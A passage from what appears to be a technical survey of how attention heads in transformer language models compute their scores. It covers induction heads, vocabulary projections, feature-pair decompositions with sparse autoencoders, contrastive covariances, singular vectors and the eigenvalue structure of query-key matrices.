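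This is a modest advantage on a weak test, which checks whether the heads have a known role, not whether the two heads in a pair interact. The new measure also misses some links found by experiments on that task. It gives equal weight to a direction that the later head barely reads and one that dominates its scores. Yamagiwa and colleagues criticise the composition score because it changes when the same matrix product is factored differently. But factoring it differently, for example by stretching the residual stream, also changes the angles between subspaces. Both measures are best used to decide which pairs of heads to examine on real text.

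### How an induction head uses composition

The later heads in the two-layer model are induction heads. They attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will come next. For example, the name "Dursley" may be split into "D", "urs" and "ley". When the model reaches "urs" for the second time, an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

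A single token table cannot produce this behaviour. The direct score of "ley" from "urs" is the same wherever "ley" occurs, whether or not it follows another "urs". The simplest mechanism needs one head from each layer:

1. A first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it. At the first "ley", it writes W_OV^g e_urs into the residual stream.
2. The induction head forms its query at the second "urs" from that token's embedding, and its key at "ley" from what the earlier head wrote there.
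3. The key-composed term for this pair is e_urs^T W_QK^h W_OV^g e_urs. It is a diagonal entry of the table M = W_E^T W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E, because the token is the same on both sides.
4. If the diagonal entries of M are large compared with the rest of their rows, "ley" gets the highest score.
5. The induction head's OV circuit copies "ley" to the output.

For example, suppose the text is A B C A and M, after division by √d_head, has 5 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The last A gives B a score of 5, because the token before B is A, and gives the other three positions 0. The head then puts exp(5)/(exp(5) + 3) ≈ 98% of its attention on B.

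The rule doesn't depend on which tokens usually follow each other. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by repeating a sequence of random tokens three times and finding that the heads still attended to the right places. When a token has no earlier occurrence, the heads mostly attend to the start of the text.

The scoring rule compares "urs" with another occurrence of "urs", although the attention pattern alone would suggest that the head links "urs" to "ley". That other occurrence is at neither of the two positions that the pattern connects.

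A head can attend to matching vectors without copying them. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes a second-layer head whose query-key form resembles the identity matrix, so it attends to vectors similar to the current one. Its OV circuit resembles a negative identity matrix, so it subtracts the vectors it attends to.

### What positive eigenvalues show

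M has as many entries as T, so Elhage and colleagues use its eigenvalues to summarise whether it matches equal tokens. If M v = λv with a positive λ, the combination of tokens v has a positive score with itself. A common summary is Σλ / Σ|λ|, which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and typically near 0 for a random matrix. The eigenvalues are quick to compute. A product AB has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BA, so we can reorder the factors of M into a matrix with only 64 rows and columns.

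All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues both in this table and in their OV table. Elhage and colleagues consider whether this result is circular, since they had selected these heads for their strong composition through keys. They answer that a matrix product can be large without having positive eigenvalues. This answer still holds after the correction, although the selection was more closely related to the eigenvalue test than they realised. Leaving aside the embeddings, the quantity they had computed by mistake is the norm of a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as W_QK^h W_OV^g, but that norm does not determine the signs of the eigenvalues.

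The sum of a table's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that the diagonal is positive on average. An individual token may still fail to match itself. For example, the two-token table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the second token's scores are 2 for the first token and −1 for itself.

The test can also miss a head that matches perfectly. The table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1. Subtracting 2 from every entry gives a table with rows (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), whose eigenvalues are −3 and 1, but the attention is the same. Subtracting each row's mean first gives both tables the eigenvalues 1 and 0. A more direct test is to count how often the diagonal entry is the largest in its row, since adding a constant to a row doesn't affect that.

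### Testing the simple account

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measured how much of the behaviour of real induction heads this mechanism explains, in a model with two attention layers of eight heads each. Causal scrubbing takes every input that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis and recomputes it from a different, randomly chosen text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's predictions should not get worse.

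The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens where induction tends to help. Giving the induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The table shows how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered, first with only one type of input restricted and then with all three.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
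| Also other first-layer heads, with average attention to the current token and, for keys, the previous one | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The simple account recovered only 35%. Its weakest part was the claim that queries depend only on the current token's embedding. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token or to copies of it, so they add a transformed version of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads use this version too, so the query-composed and doubly composed terms matter as well as the key-composed one. Extending the hypothesis to three tokens also helped, probably because a longer match is better evidence that a phrase is repeating.

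A more specific hypothesis treated the heads that attend to copies as if, for the queries, they attended only to the current token. It recovered 86%. In the one small model tested, the general idea of matching a shifted key therefore still holds, but a table built from raw embeddings and one earlier head describes only part of the scoring rule.

### Reading deeper heads through the vocabulary

Expanding every path isn't practical in a deep model. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, propose reading a head in any layer as a table over the vocabulary, without tracing its inputs back. They start from an exact identity. If R is a matrix for which W_E R is the identity, then

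x_i^T W_QK^h x_j = (W_E^T x_i)^T [R W_QK^h R^T] (W_E^T x_j).

The vector W_E^T x_i gives position i a score for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, which uses the same embeddings for input and output, these scores are roughly the logits the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. The matrix in square brackets describes how the two positions' vocabulary scores interact.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replace R with W_E^T, which gives the table T again. They do this because people can only read the largest entries of a list of 50,000, and with an exact inverse those entries represent the vector poorly. With this replacement, the identity no longer holds, even up to a constant, unless W_E W_E^T is a multiple of the identity matrix, which is unlikely when the embeddings are concentrated in a small part of the residual stream. Each entry of T is still the score the head would compute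 if the residual stream contained exactly one token's embedding at each position, but that condition rarely holds in deep layers.

Their evidence for query-key matrices is mostly qualitative. They examined the strongest token pairs in a few hand-picked heads of the 384 in GPT-2 medium and reported interpretable patterns. They also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews, and found that the changes in its query and key weights often corresponded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". Their quantitative comparison with the model's activations covered the feed-forward, value and output weights, but left out the query and key weights.

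The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that projecting onto the vocabulary assumes intermediate vectors use the same directions as the output, and that this assumption may be less accurate inside attention layers than in the residual stream. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) disputes a related assumption, that a position in a deep layer still represents the token that entered there.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested vocabulary tables on a much larger scale, but for OV matrices. They checked whether each head's table encodes any of 20 relations, such as country to capital, and compared the results with the head's output on real prompts. For most relations, the correlation between table and output across heads in Llama-3.1 8B was above 0.7. Removing the heads identified for the country-to-capital relation reduced Pythia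 12B's accuracy on that task from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it to 95%.

Elhelo and Geva also found two problems with reading off the largest entries, as Dar and colleagues had done. Tokens with long embedding vectors tend to dominate, and many of the top entries may come from a single row. Elhelo and Geva instead selected the tokens to which the head responds most strongly relative to the length of their embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the resulting pairs had almost no overlap with the largest entries. Both problems apply equally to query-key tables. The method worked less well in early layers, where an automatic procedure found a pattern in 20% to 60% of heads, compared with 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva leave query-key matrices to future work. Success with OV matrices doesn't automatically carry over, because an OV matrix in a late layer writes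 towards the output, where vocabulary directions have a direct effect, whereas the scores from a query-key matrix depend on what its inputs contain.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough test of a query-key matrix in *Copy Suppression*, on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (both numbered from zero). If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, this head attends to that token and lowers its probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it attends to "love" and makes a second "love" less likely.

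The table used each token's output embedding for queries, since the head should respond to what the model is about to predict. It used each token's vector after the first feed-forward layer for keys. The largest entry was on the diagonal in 95.72% of rows. The diagonal was much less dominant when both sides used the key-side vectors, so the head matches predictions to earlier tokens rather than matching any two similar vectors. A table with raw embeddings on both sides would not have shown this distinction.

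McDougall and colleagues also intervened on the running model. They kept the head's contributions from only the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position, and replaced all others with their averages. This preserved 95.2% of the head's effect on the output, measured by how far the predictions moved. The result strongly supports the description of where the head gets its useful information, but the experiment kept the head's actual attention weights. When they reduced the queries to the directions of tokens in the vocabulary, they recovered less of the effect, and they acknowledge that the table isn't a completely faithful model of the head.

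## Can an attention score be split into interactions between features?

A vector deep in the network represents properties that no single token stands for, such as being the name of an aunt or the correct option in a list. A table over the vocabulary describes these properties poorly, so researchers divide the residual stream into other parts. Because the attention score is bilinear, any such division splits it into one term for each pair of parts. Most researchers use features, which are directions in the residual stream that each represent one property of the input.

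### From features to a table of terms

A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of feature activations, each zero or positive, and its decoder adds up the feature directions weighted by these feature activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the feature activations, so only a few features are active on any token. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses autoencoders trained on GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 features, which is 32 times d_model.

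The reconstruction is never perfect, so the residual stream at position i is

x_i = Σ_p f_p(i) d_p + b + ε_i,

where f_p(i) is the activation of feature p, d_p is its direction, b is a constant bias, and ε_i is the reconstruction error. Substituting this and the same expression for x_j into the score gives

s_ij = Σ_p Σ_t f_p(i) f_t(j) d_p^T W_QK^h d_t + Σ_t f_t(j) b^T W_QK^h d_t + c_i + (terms containing an error).

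The double sum has one term for each pair of features. Each term multiplies two activations, which depend on the text, by the coupling d_p^T W_QK^h d_t, which depends only on the weights and the dictionary. The second sum weights each key feature by a fixed amount, whatever the query. c_i collects the terms with the bias on the key side, including the product of the two biases. It is the same for every source, so it cancels in the softmax.

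For example, suppose a head with d_head = 2 reads a text about Aunt Sally and a man called Bob. The receiving token, a second "Aunt", has two active features, "a name comes next" with activation 2 and "aunt" with activation 1, which the head maps to the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. The source token "Sally" has the features "name" with activation 3 and "name of an aunt" with activation 2, which the head maps to the keys (2, 0) and (1, 2) respectively. Ignoring bias and error, the terms are as follows.

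| | name | name of an aunt |
|---|---|---|
| a name comes next | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| aunt | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

They add up to 20, which is also the dot product of the complete query, (2, 1), and the complete key, (8, 4).

A different dictionary would split the same score differently. If it had one feature for everything in the vector of "Sally", the table would have a single column with entries of 16 and 4. The head and its inputs determine the total, but the terms also depend on how the autoencoder divides the vectors.

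### How many features can take part

If the columns of D are the feature directions, the couplings form the matrix D^T W_QK^h D. For a dictionary of 24,576 features, this matrix has about 604 million entries, but its rank is at most d_head, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The matrix of terms for one pair of positions also has rank at most d_head.

A head can respond to at most d_head pairs of features if the coupling between all other pairs must be exactly zero, because a diagonal table with N nonzero entries has rank N. Allowing small unwanted couplings removes this limit, as it did for token pairs. If each wanted pair shares a random direction in a 64-dimensional query-key space and has a coupling of 1, the unwanted couplings have a standard deviation of 1/8, the same as the dot products of random keys.

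The number of features active at once matters more. With three equally active features at each position and one wanted pair, the sum of the eight unwanted terms has a standard deviation of √8/8 ≈ 0.35. With eight features at each position, there are 63 unwanted terms, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the wanted term. A head can therefore recognise many more than d_head pairs of features if only a few of the features it reads are active at once.

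Overlap can also make one interaction look like several. Suppose a head responds to the difference between features A and B at both positions. The coupling table then has positive entries for A with A and B with B, and negative entries for A with B and B with A. One head in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, has nearly this pattern for a feature for conditional phrases and one for technical performance terms. Ignoring position encodings, the features have couplings of 0.328 and 0.322 with themselves, and −0.327 and −0.324 with each other. These four entries are almost exactly the rank-1 table of a single difference, but someone reading them separately would count two attractions and two repulsions.

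### Feature pairs in GPT-2 small

Ge and colleagues used this expansion to explain attention inside circuits. They first traced an output back through the OV circuits and feed-forward layers with the attention patterns held fixed, then expanded the scores of the heads that mattered. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings and on the output of each layer, so a term also shows where in the model its two features came from.

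One of their examples is the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an induction head in layer 5 (counting from zero) attends to the first "M" and helps predict another "M". The largest terms in its attention score come from interactions between a "Web" feature at the receiving position and a "the previous token was Web" feature at the source. The source feature comes mainly from a previous-token head in layer 2. The standard account of induction uses the same two features, but they were found here without assuming that queries consist of raw embeddings.

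Feature pairs can also distinguish mechanisms that use the same heads. GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", and does the same when the sentence begins "When Mary and John". Ge and colleagues found that the two cases involve the same heads but different features. In the first sentence, the final heads attend to "Mary" through a feature for names that follow "and". In the second, "Mary" comes before "and", and the heads appear to attend to it through a feature for the main subject of a text. Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous and warn that analyses of single inputs may not generalise.

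### Case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the expansion to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. They call the terms "QK attributions". Anthropic's earlier graphs of how features influence each other kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could show that the model copied a word from an earlier token but not why it attended to that token.

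The method trains an autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer. To find the relevant heads, Kamath and colleagues compute a "head loading" for each link from a feature s at position j to a feature t one layer later at position i:

f_s f_t (d_t^T W_OV^h d_s) A_ij^h.

This is the part of the link that head h carries. They then list the terms of that head's score by size. They also tried decomposing each layer's output separately, but the errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the results.

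Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads that carry this information attend to a token both for being a name and for being an aunt's or uncle's name. An earlier set of heads marks "Sally" as an aunt's or uncle's name by attending from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at the receiving position paired with a "title before a name" feature at the source. These heads therefore attend to the previous token at least partly because of what it is. Kamath and colleagues did not analyse the effect of position, which would matter if the text contained several names with titles.

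To test the account, they scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only as inputs to the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. Removing these features made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when the attention patterns of the other heads were frozen, which suggests that the other heads otherwise compensate. This is good evidence that the features direct the attention of these heads as a group, but weaker evidence about any one head.

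If a prompt mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two interactions contribute to the attention scores. A "Mary" feature at the receiving position pairs with a "token after Mary" feature at the source, and features for the names of aunts and uncles pair with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. The table of interactions between these features must therefore have a rank of at least 2, since at rank 1 at least one cross term would be strong, as in the table of professions and workplaces. Kamath and colleagues also found many smaller terms, including one between the query-side bias and general name features, which raises these heads' scores for names regardless of the query token.

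Given the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' (the opposite of "small" is), the model predicts "grand" ("large"). The heads that turn "small" features into "large" features respond to "opposite" features at the receiving position. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model predict "petit" itself or synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening "adjective" features at the source had a similar but smaller effect.

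The model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended and gives 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that retrieve the letter attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of this preference comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, but they do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to A or C. They could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because the error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

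The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this. The term between "yellow" and "banana" features is positive in the first group of heads and negative in the second, while the term between "red" and "banana" features has the opposite signs. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

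These are selected examples from one model. The interventions confirm that certain features can change attention and answers, but they don't show how often a short list of terms is enough to explain a score. The split also relies on a linear approximation of layer normalisation, and Kamath and colleagues describe it for attention without rotary encodings.

### Why the largest term may explain nothing

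A table of terms explains one score, but attention depends on the differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that understanding why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it didn't attend to others, and that they have no automatic way to find the terms responsible.

The Aunt Sally example illustrates the problem. Suppose the only other source is "Bob", which has the "name" feature with activation 3 but not the "name of an aunt" feature. Bob's score is 12 and Sally's is 20, so after division by √2 Sally gets 99.7% of the attention. The largest term in Sally's table is the 12 between "a name comes next" and "name". Removing it for both sources leaves Sally with 8 and Bob with 0, and Sally still gets 99.7%. Removing the two terms of 4 leaves both scores at 12, and each source gets half. The largest term does not affect the choice between Sally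 and Bob, although it does explain why both names get more attention than a word with no name features.

We can correct for this by subtracting one source's table from the other's. The result is the table for the difference x_j − x_m, which for Sally and Bob contains only the two 4s. But the explanation then depends on which source we subtract, and a long text has thousands to choose from.

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, compare all sources at once. They split the residual stream at each source into components, one for each layer or head that wrote to it, which requires no dictionary. For a fixed query, each component adds one number to each source's score. They rank the components by the standard deviation of these numbers across sources, since a component that adds the same amount to every source has no effect on attention. In the example, the "name"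 feature would have a standard deviation of zero across Sally and Bob.

The ranking feeds into a method that traces a prediction back through the model. On GPT-2 small, the method recovered the three known links between groups of heads in the name-completion task, and Chen and colleagues report that removing components has effects that the scores predict. However, the standard deviation gives equal weight to all sources. A component that makes an already ignored token even less attractive can rank highly without changing the attention pattern. For small changes, the softmax provides a more suitable comparison. If a component adds t_j to the score of source j, strengthening the component slightly raises the attention to j in proportion to

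A_ij (t_j − Σ_m A_im t_m).

The baseline is the attention-weighted average contribution, so tokens that receive little attention barely affect it. But the formula gives values close to zero when one source has nearly all the attention, as Sally does, even if removing the component entirely would change the outcome.

### From feature pairs to rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, address competition by including the information the head moves. They trained autoencoders on the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small and used existing autoencoders for the inputs. For each output feature, they computed two kinds of score from the weights. The attention score of a query feature and a key feature is their coupling through W_QK^h. The value score of a key feature measures how strongly it activates the output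 feature if the head attends to it.

The two numbers together give three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule applies if a query feature attends to a key feature with a positive value score. For example, "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city promotes "English".
- An absence rule applies if the query feature attends even more strongly to a second key feature, whose value score is negative. The name "Montreal" could suppress "English" in this way.
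- A counting rule applies if the result depends on how often a feature occurs. One feature in the first layer, for example, tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

An absence rule depends on competition in the softmax, so the score of the first key feature would not show it. One output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small activates on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address. If the text also contains "twitter", that token draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. A list of texts that activate the feature would suggest that it stands for web addresses in general, because the list omits texts that suppress it.

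There are too many pairs to examine, so Friedman and colleagues select the 100 key features with the highest value scores and the 100 query features that attend most strongly to each. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much the output feature changes on sample texts when the coupling changes. According to the abstract, around 100 skip-gram rules describe most output features well, but the results are worse in later layers.

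The test is fairly easy because the rules only have to separate the texts on which a feature is most active from texts on which it is completely inactive. A list of 100 rules is also long for an explanation. A rule counts as satisfied whenever its two features are active and have positive scores, regardless of how much attention the source received.

Friedman and colleagues tested absence rules directly by adding one to four copies of the competing word to the front of texts that activate a first-layer feature. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became on average, which supports the rules. In natural text, the competing feature was present in 5% to 25% of the cases in which a skip-gram rule applied. The share of output features that have such a competitor is less clear, because they put it at over a quarter in one place and at a majority in another.

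The rules also assume that the same key feature attracts attention and determines what the head writes. This is often false. For example, a head may attend to the previous token because of its position, then copy information about whether that token is an adjective. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this and leave rules that use different features for the two roles to future work.

### Starting from a contrast

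A researcher who already has a property in mind can find out how a head uses it without training a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this by comparing pairs of positions that match in the property with pairs that don't:

1. They collect queries q and, for each, a key k that matches the query in the chosen property and another that doesn't, keeping other properties the same where possible.
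2. They average the matrix q k^T, which has d_head rows and columns, over the matching pairs to get C^+, and over the others to get C^−.
3. They subtract the second from the first: ΔC = C^+ − C^−.
4. They take the singular value decomposition of ΔC and keep as many components as they need for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The left singular vectors span the property's subspace among queries, and the right ones span its subspace among keys.

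Step 3 cancels anything that contributes equally to matching and non-matching pairs. The diagonal entries of q k^T add up to the dot product of q and k, so the diagonal of ΔC adds up to the average score of matching pairs minus the average score of non-matching pairs. The method therefore explains a difference between scores. A component σ u v^T contributes σ u^T v to this difference, so it increases the difference only to the extent that its query direction u and key direction v point the same way.

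The subspaces depend on the coordinates used for the query-key space. Changing a head's query and key coordinates with a matrix S turns ΔC into S ΔC S^−1. This preserves the exact rank and the sum of the diagonal, but if S stretches the space, the singular values and the angles between directions change.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a head they trained on artificial data. Each of 16 items carried two hidden variables and one of ten labels, and the head had to find the item whose variables matched those in the query. The method recovered the number of dimensions in each variable as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. To check the subspaces, Lee and colleagues swapped the coordinates of the correct item's key with those of a random other item's key within both subspaces. All the attention moved to the other item, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size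 had much less effect.

If the variables together had more dimensions than d_head, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. Even with enough dimensions, the head sometimes split a variable into its independent coordinates. The method finds the property the researcher defined, which need not be a unit the model uses.

Lee and colleagues then studied two kinds of heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and obtained further results in Qwen 3 4B Instruct. Some heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. For each of five categories, ΔC had rank 1. This is expected if the queries for "fruit" are all similar, because ΔC is then approximately the outer product of the average query and the difference between the average key of fruits and that of other items, and any such product has rank 1. An intervention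 provided stronger evidence. Swapping the coordinates of two items within the five-dimensional space of all five categories moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping random coordinates did. Some of the attention didn't move, so these heads also use other information.

The second group of heads retrieves the answers to questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" after a list of nine objects and their boxes. Earlier research showed that models can find the answer by the pair's position in the list or by the object's identity. The contrast for order gave two or three dimensions in most heads, and the contrast for identity gave nine or ten. Swapping coordinates in either subspace moved some of the attention from the correct box to another, and swapping them in both moved most of it.

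Lee and colleagues also split each token's score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In one example, the order part was wrongly high for one box and the identity part was wrongly high for another. The attention weights might have hidden these mistakes. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the split depends on which is removed first. Lee and colleagues remove order first because it has fewer dimensions.

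### Reading features from the weights

Singular components come directly from W_QK^h, so computing them requires neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. They would be a convenient source of features if the model's own features happened to point along them.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used composition scores in *Talking Heads* to study which heads communicate. A score for two whole heads can miss a strong connection through one direction, because it averages over all the directions the earlier head writes to. Merullo and colleagues therefore decomposed the earlier head's OV matrix and scored each component separately. For a component that writes along a unit vector u, the score for composition through keys is ‖W_QK^h u‖ / ‖W_QK^h‖. In GPT-2 small, single components dominated the connections of the heads that steer the model away from a repeated name. One head that detects repeated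 tokens communicated with those heads mostly through two of its components.

Franco and Crovella applied the same idea to the scores on particular texts in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024). They found that a few singular components often account for a score, and that some singular vectors in GPT-2 correlate with word features that matter for completing sentences with the right name. This is compatible with O'Desky's finding that a typical head has dozens of components of similar strength, because a head could use different components for different pairs of tokens.

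A few large terms can account for an attention score even if the components mean nothing. If 64 terms were independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their sum would have a typical size of 8, and the five largest would add up to about 9. Sparsity is therefore evidence that the components are meaningful only if the score is sparser in them than it would be in random directions.

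Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask why features should align with singular vectors. They trained a small autoencoder together with an attention head. The autoencoder had to represent 20 features in 10 dimensions, and the head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present in the query token and another in the source. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the corresponding query and key directions were the two chosen features. The directions also matched the features when they trained a model with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, and the singular values followed the intended strengths of the pairs.

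For a single pair, they also prove which way the singular vectors point after training. If the columns of X are the features that can occur in the query token, and x_1 is the one that matters, the query singular vector is proportional to (X X^T)^−1 x_1. A corresponding formula gives the key singular vector. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, X X^T is a multiple of the identity, so the query singular vector points exactly along x_1.

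When features are unevenly spread, a singular vector can point away from the feature's direction. Suppose there are only two features, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The formula gives the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to x_2 and 37 degrees away from x_1. The head reads along this direction because x_2 would otherwise affect the score. A singular vector therefore shows the direction a head uses to detect a feature, which can differ from the direction that represents the feature in the residual stream.

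Singular vectors are perpendicular, so several features can align with them only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. In the toy model, training makes the chosen features nearly perpendicular because overlap makes reconstruction worse. A language model has hundreds of heads that read the same residual stream, so its features can't be arranged to suit every head. If a head responds to more than d_head feature pairs, it must also use overlapping directions, and its singular vectors then mix several features. Singular vectors with equal singular values are also not unique, so they may not match individual features.

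Franco and colleagues report that attention scores in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open language models, are sparse in the way alignment would predict. They also cite more direct evidence from Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, who in 2025 activated or suppressed separate computations within a single head by intervening along individual singular directions. According to Lee and colleagues, a 2025 sequel by Franco and Crovella found low-rank query-key subspaces with a causal role in a circuit.

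### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves unexplained | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tables | A trained dictionary and a text | Error terms, and competition unless one compares sources | Scaling features in the QK circuits of selected heads |
| Rules | Dictionaries for a head's inputs and outputs | Cases where different features attract attention and determine the output | Adding competing words to texts, in the first layer |
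| Contrastive covariances | Examples that differ in a known property | Everything outside the chosen contrasts | Swapping parts of two keys |
| Singular components | The weights, plus a text to explain a particular score | What a direction means, and features that overlap | Intervening along single directions |
| Division by source component | The weights and a text | What information each component wrote | Removing components |

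A contrast takes the least work for testing a specific hypothesis, since it needs no training and measures a difference between scores directly. It cannot reveal a property that nobody thought of, which is the main reason to train a dictionary. Singular components take little enough compute to find for every head in a model, but someone still has to work out what each direction responds to.

In their causal checks, Lee and colleagues measure how far attention moves, while Kamath and colleagues also look at whether the model's answer changes. Both kinds of check can show that a feature matters, but neither shows that the listed features are enough. Causal scrubbing could test that by keeping the listed terms and replacing the rest of each score with values from unrelated texts.

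## What do symmetry and eigenvalues reveal about a head?

Finding out which features a head matches takes a dictionary, a contrast or a lot of reading. Some coarser properties can be computed directly from W_QK^h, so researchers can check them for thousands of heads at once. These include whether the score between two tokens stays the same when they swap query and key roles, and whether a token's score with itself is high or low.

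### The two parts of a score

Write M for a head's query-key matrix. Like any square matrix, it is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part T:

S = (M + M^T)/2, T = (M − M^T)/2.

Swapping x and y leaves x^T S y unchanged and reverses the sign of x^T T y. The symmetric part of a score is therefore the mean of the scores that x and y give each other, and the antisymmetric part is half the difference. In the toy head from the first section, position 3 gives position 1 a score of 2, and position 1 would give position 3 a score of 0. The symmetric part is 1 in both directions, and the antisymmetric part is 1 from position 3 to position 1 and −1 from position 1 to position 3. In a model that predicts the next token, the mask allows only one direction for each pair of positions, but the same two tokens can appear in the opposite order in another text.

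If x and y are the same vector, the antisymmetric part has to equal its own negative, so it is zero. A token's score for itself, or for an identical vector elsewhere in the text, depends only on S:

x^T M x = x^T S x = Σ_r λ_r (p_r^T x)²,

where λ_r are the eigenvalues of S and p_r are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular and have length one. Positive eigenvalues raise self-scores and negative ones lower them. The attention a token gives itself can still depend on T, because T contributes to the scores of the competing sources.

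### Why half the eigenvalues are negative

In all 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined, exactly half of the symmetric part's 2 × d_head nonzero eigenvalues are negative. The symmetric part of a head in GPT-2 small has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros.

A head of rank one shows why. If M = u v^T, then S = (u v^T + v u^T)/2, and its two possibly nonzero eigenvalues are

(u·v ± |u||v|)/2.

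Since u·v can't exceed |u||v| in size, one eigenvalue of S is positive and the other negative, unless u and v lie on the same line. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the eigenvalues are 0.8 and −0.2. S has a negative eigenvalue even though the head compares its sources along v only and M has no negative entries.

O'Desky's theorem extends this to any rank. It requires that the rows of W_Q^h and W_K^h, taken together, are linearly independent, which is possible only if 2 × d_head is at most d_model. The proof has two steps:

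1. A vector in the null space of M has a self-score of zero, and this null space has at least d_model − d_head dimensions. Every nonzero combination of eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues has a positive self-score, so none of these combinations lies in the null space. There is only room for d_head such eigenvectors, and the same argument limits the negative ones to d_head.
2. Multiplying S by x gives half of (W_Q^h)^T W_K^h x + (W_K^h)^T W_Q^h x. Because the rows are independent, this is zero only if the query and the key of x are both zero. S therefore has rank 2 × d_head, so both limits in the first step must be reached.

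We can also see the two signs in the self-score itself. If a token has query q and key k, then

q·k = ¼|q + k|² − ¼|q − k|².

When the rows of the query and key matrices are all linearly independent, some vectors have a nonzero query equal to their key, which makes their self-score positive, and others have a query exactly opposite to their key, which makes it negative.

Almost all random weights satisfy the condition. The clearest exception is a head with W_K^h = W_Q^h. Its self-scores are |q|² and its nonzero eigenvalues are all positive, so low rank alone doesn't guarantee the even split.

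### A head that avoids attending to itself

In *The Self-Hating Attention Head* (2025), Migliarini studied head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (both numbered from zero). The head attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "cat" to "dog" or from "red" to "blue", but not to the word itself or other copies of it. If the text contains no other word from the category, the head attends to the start of the text.

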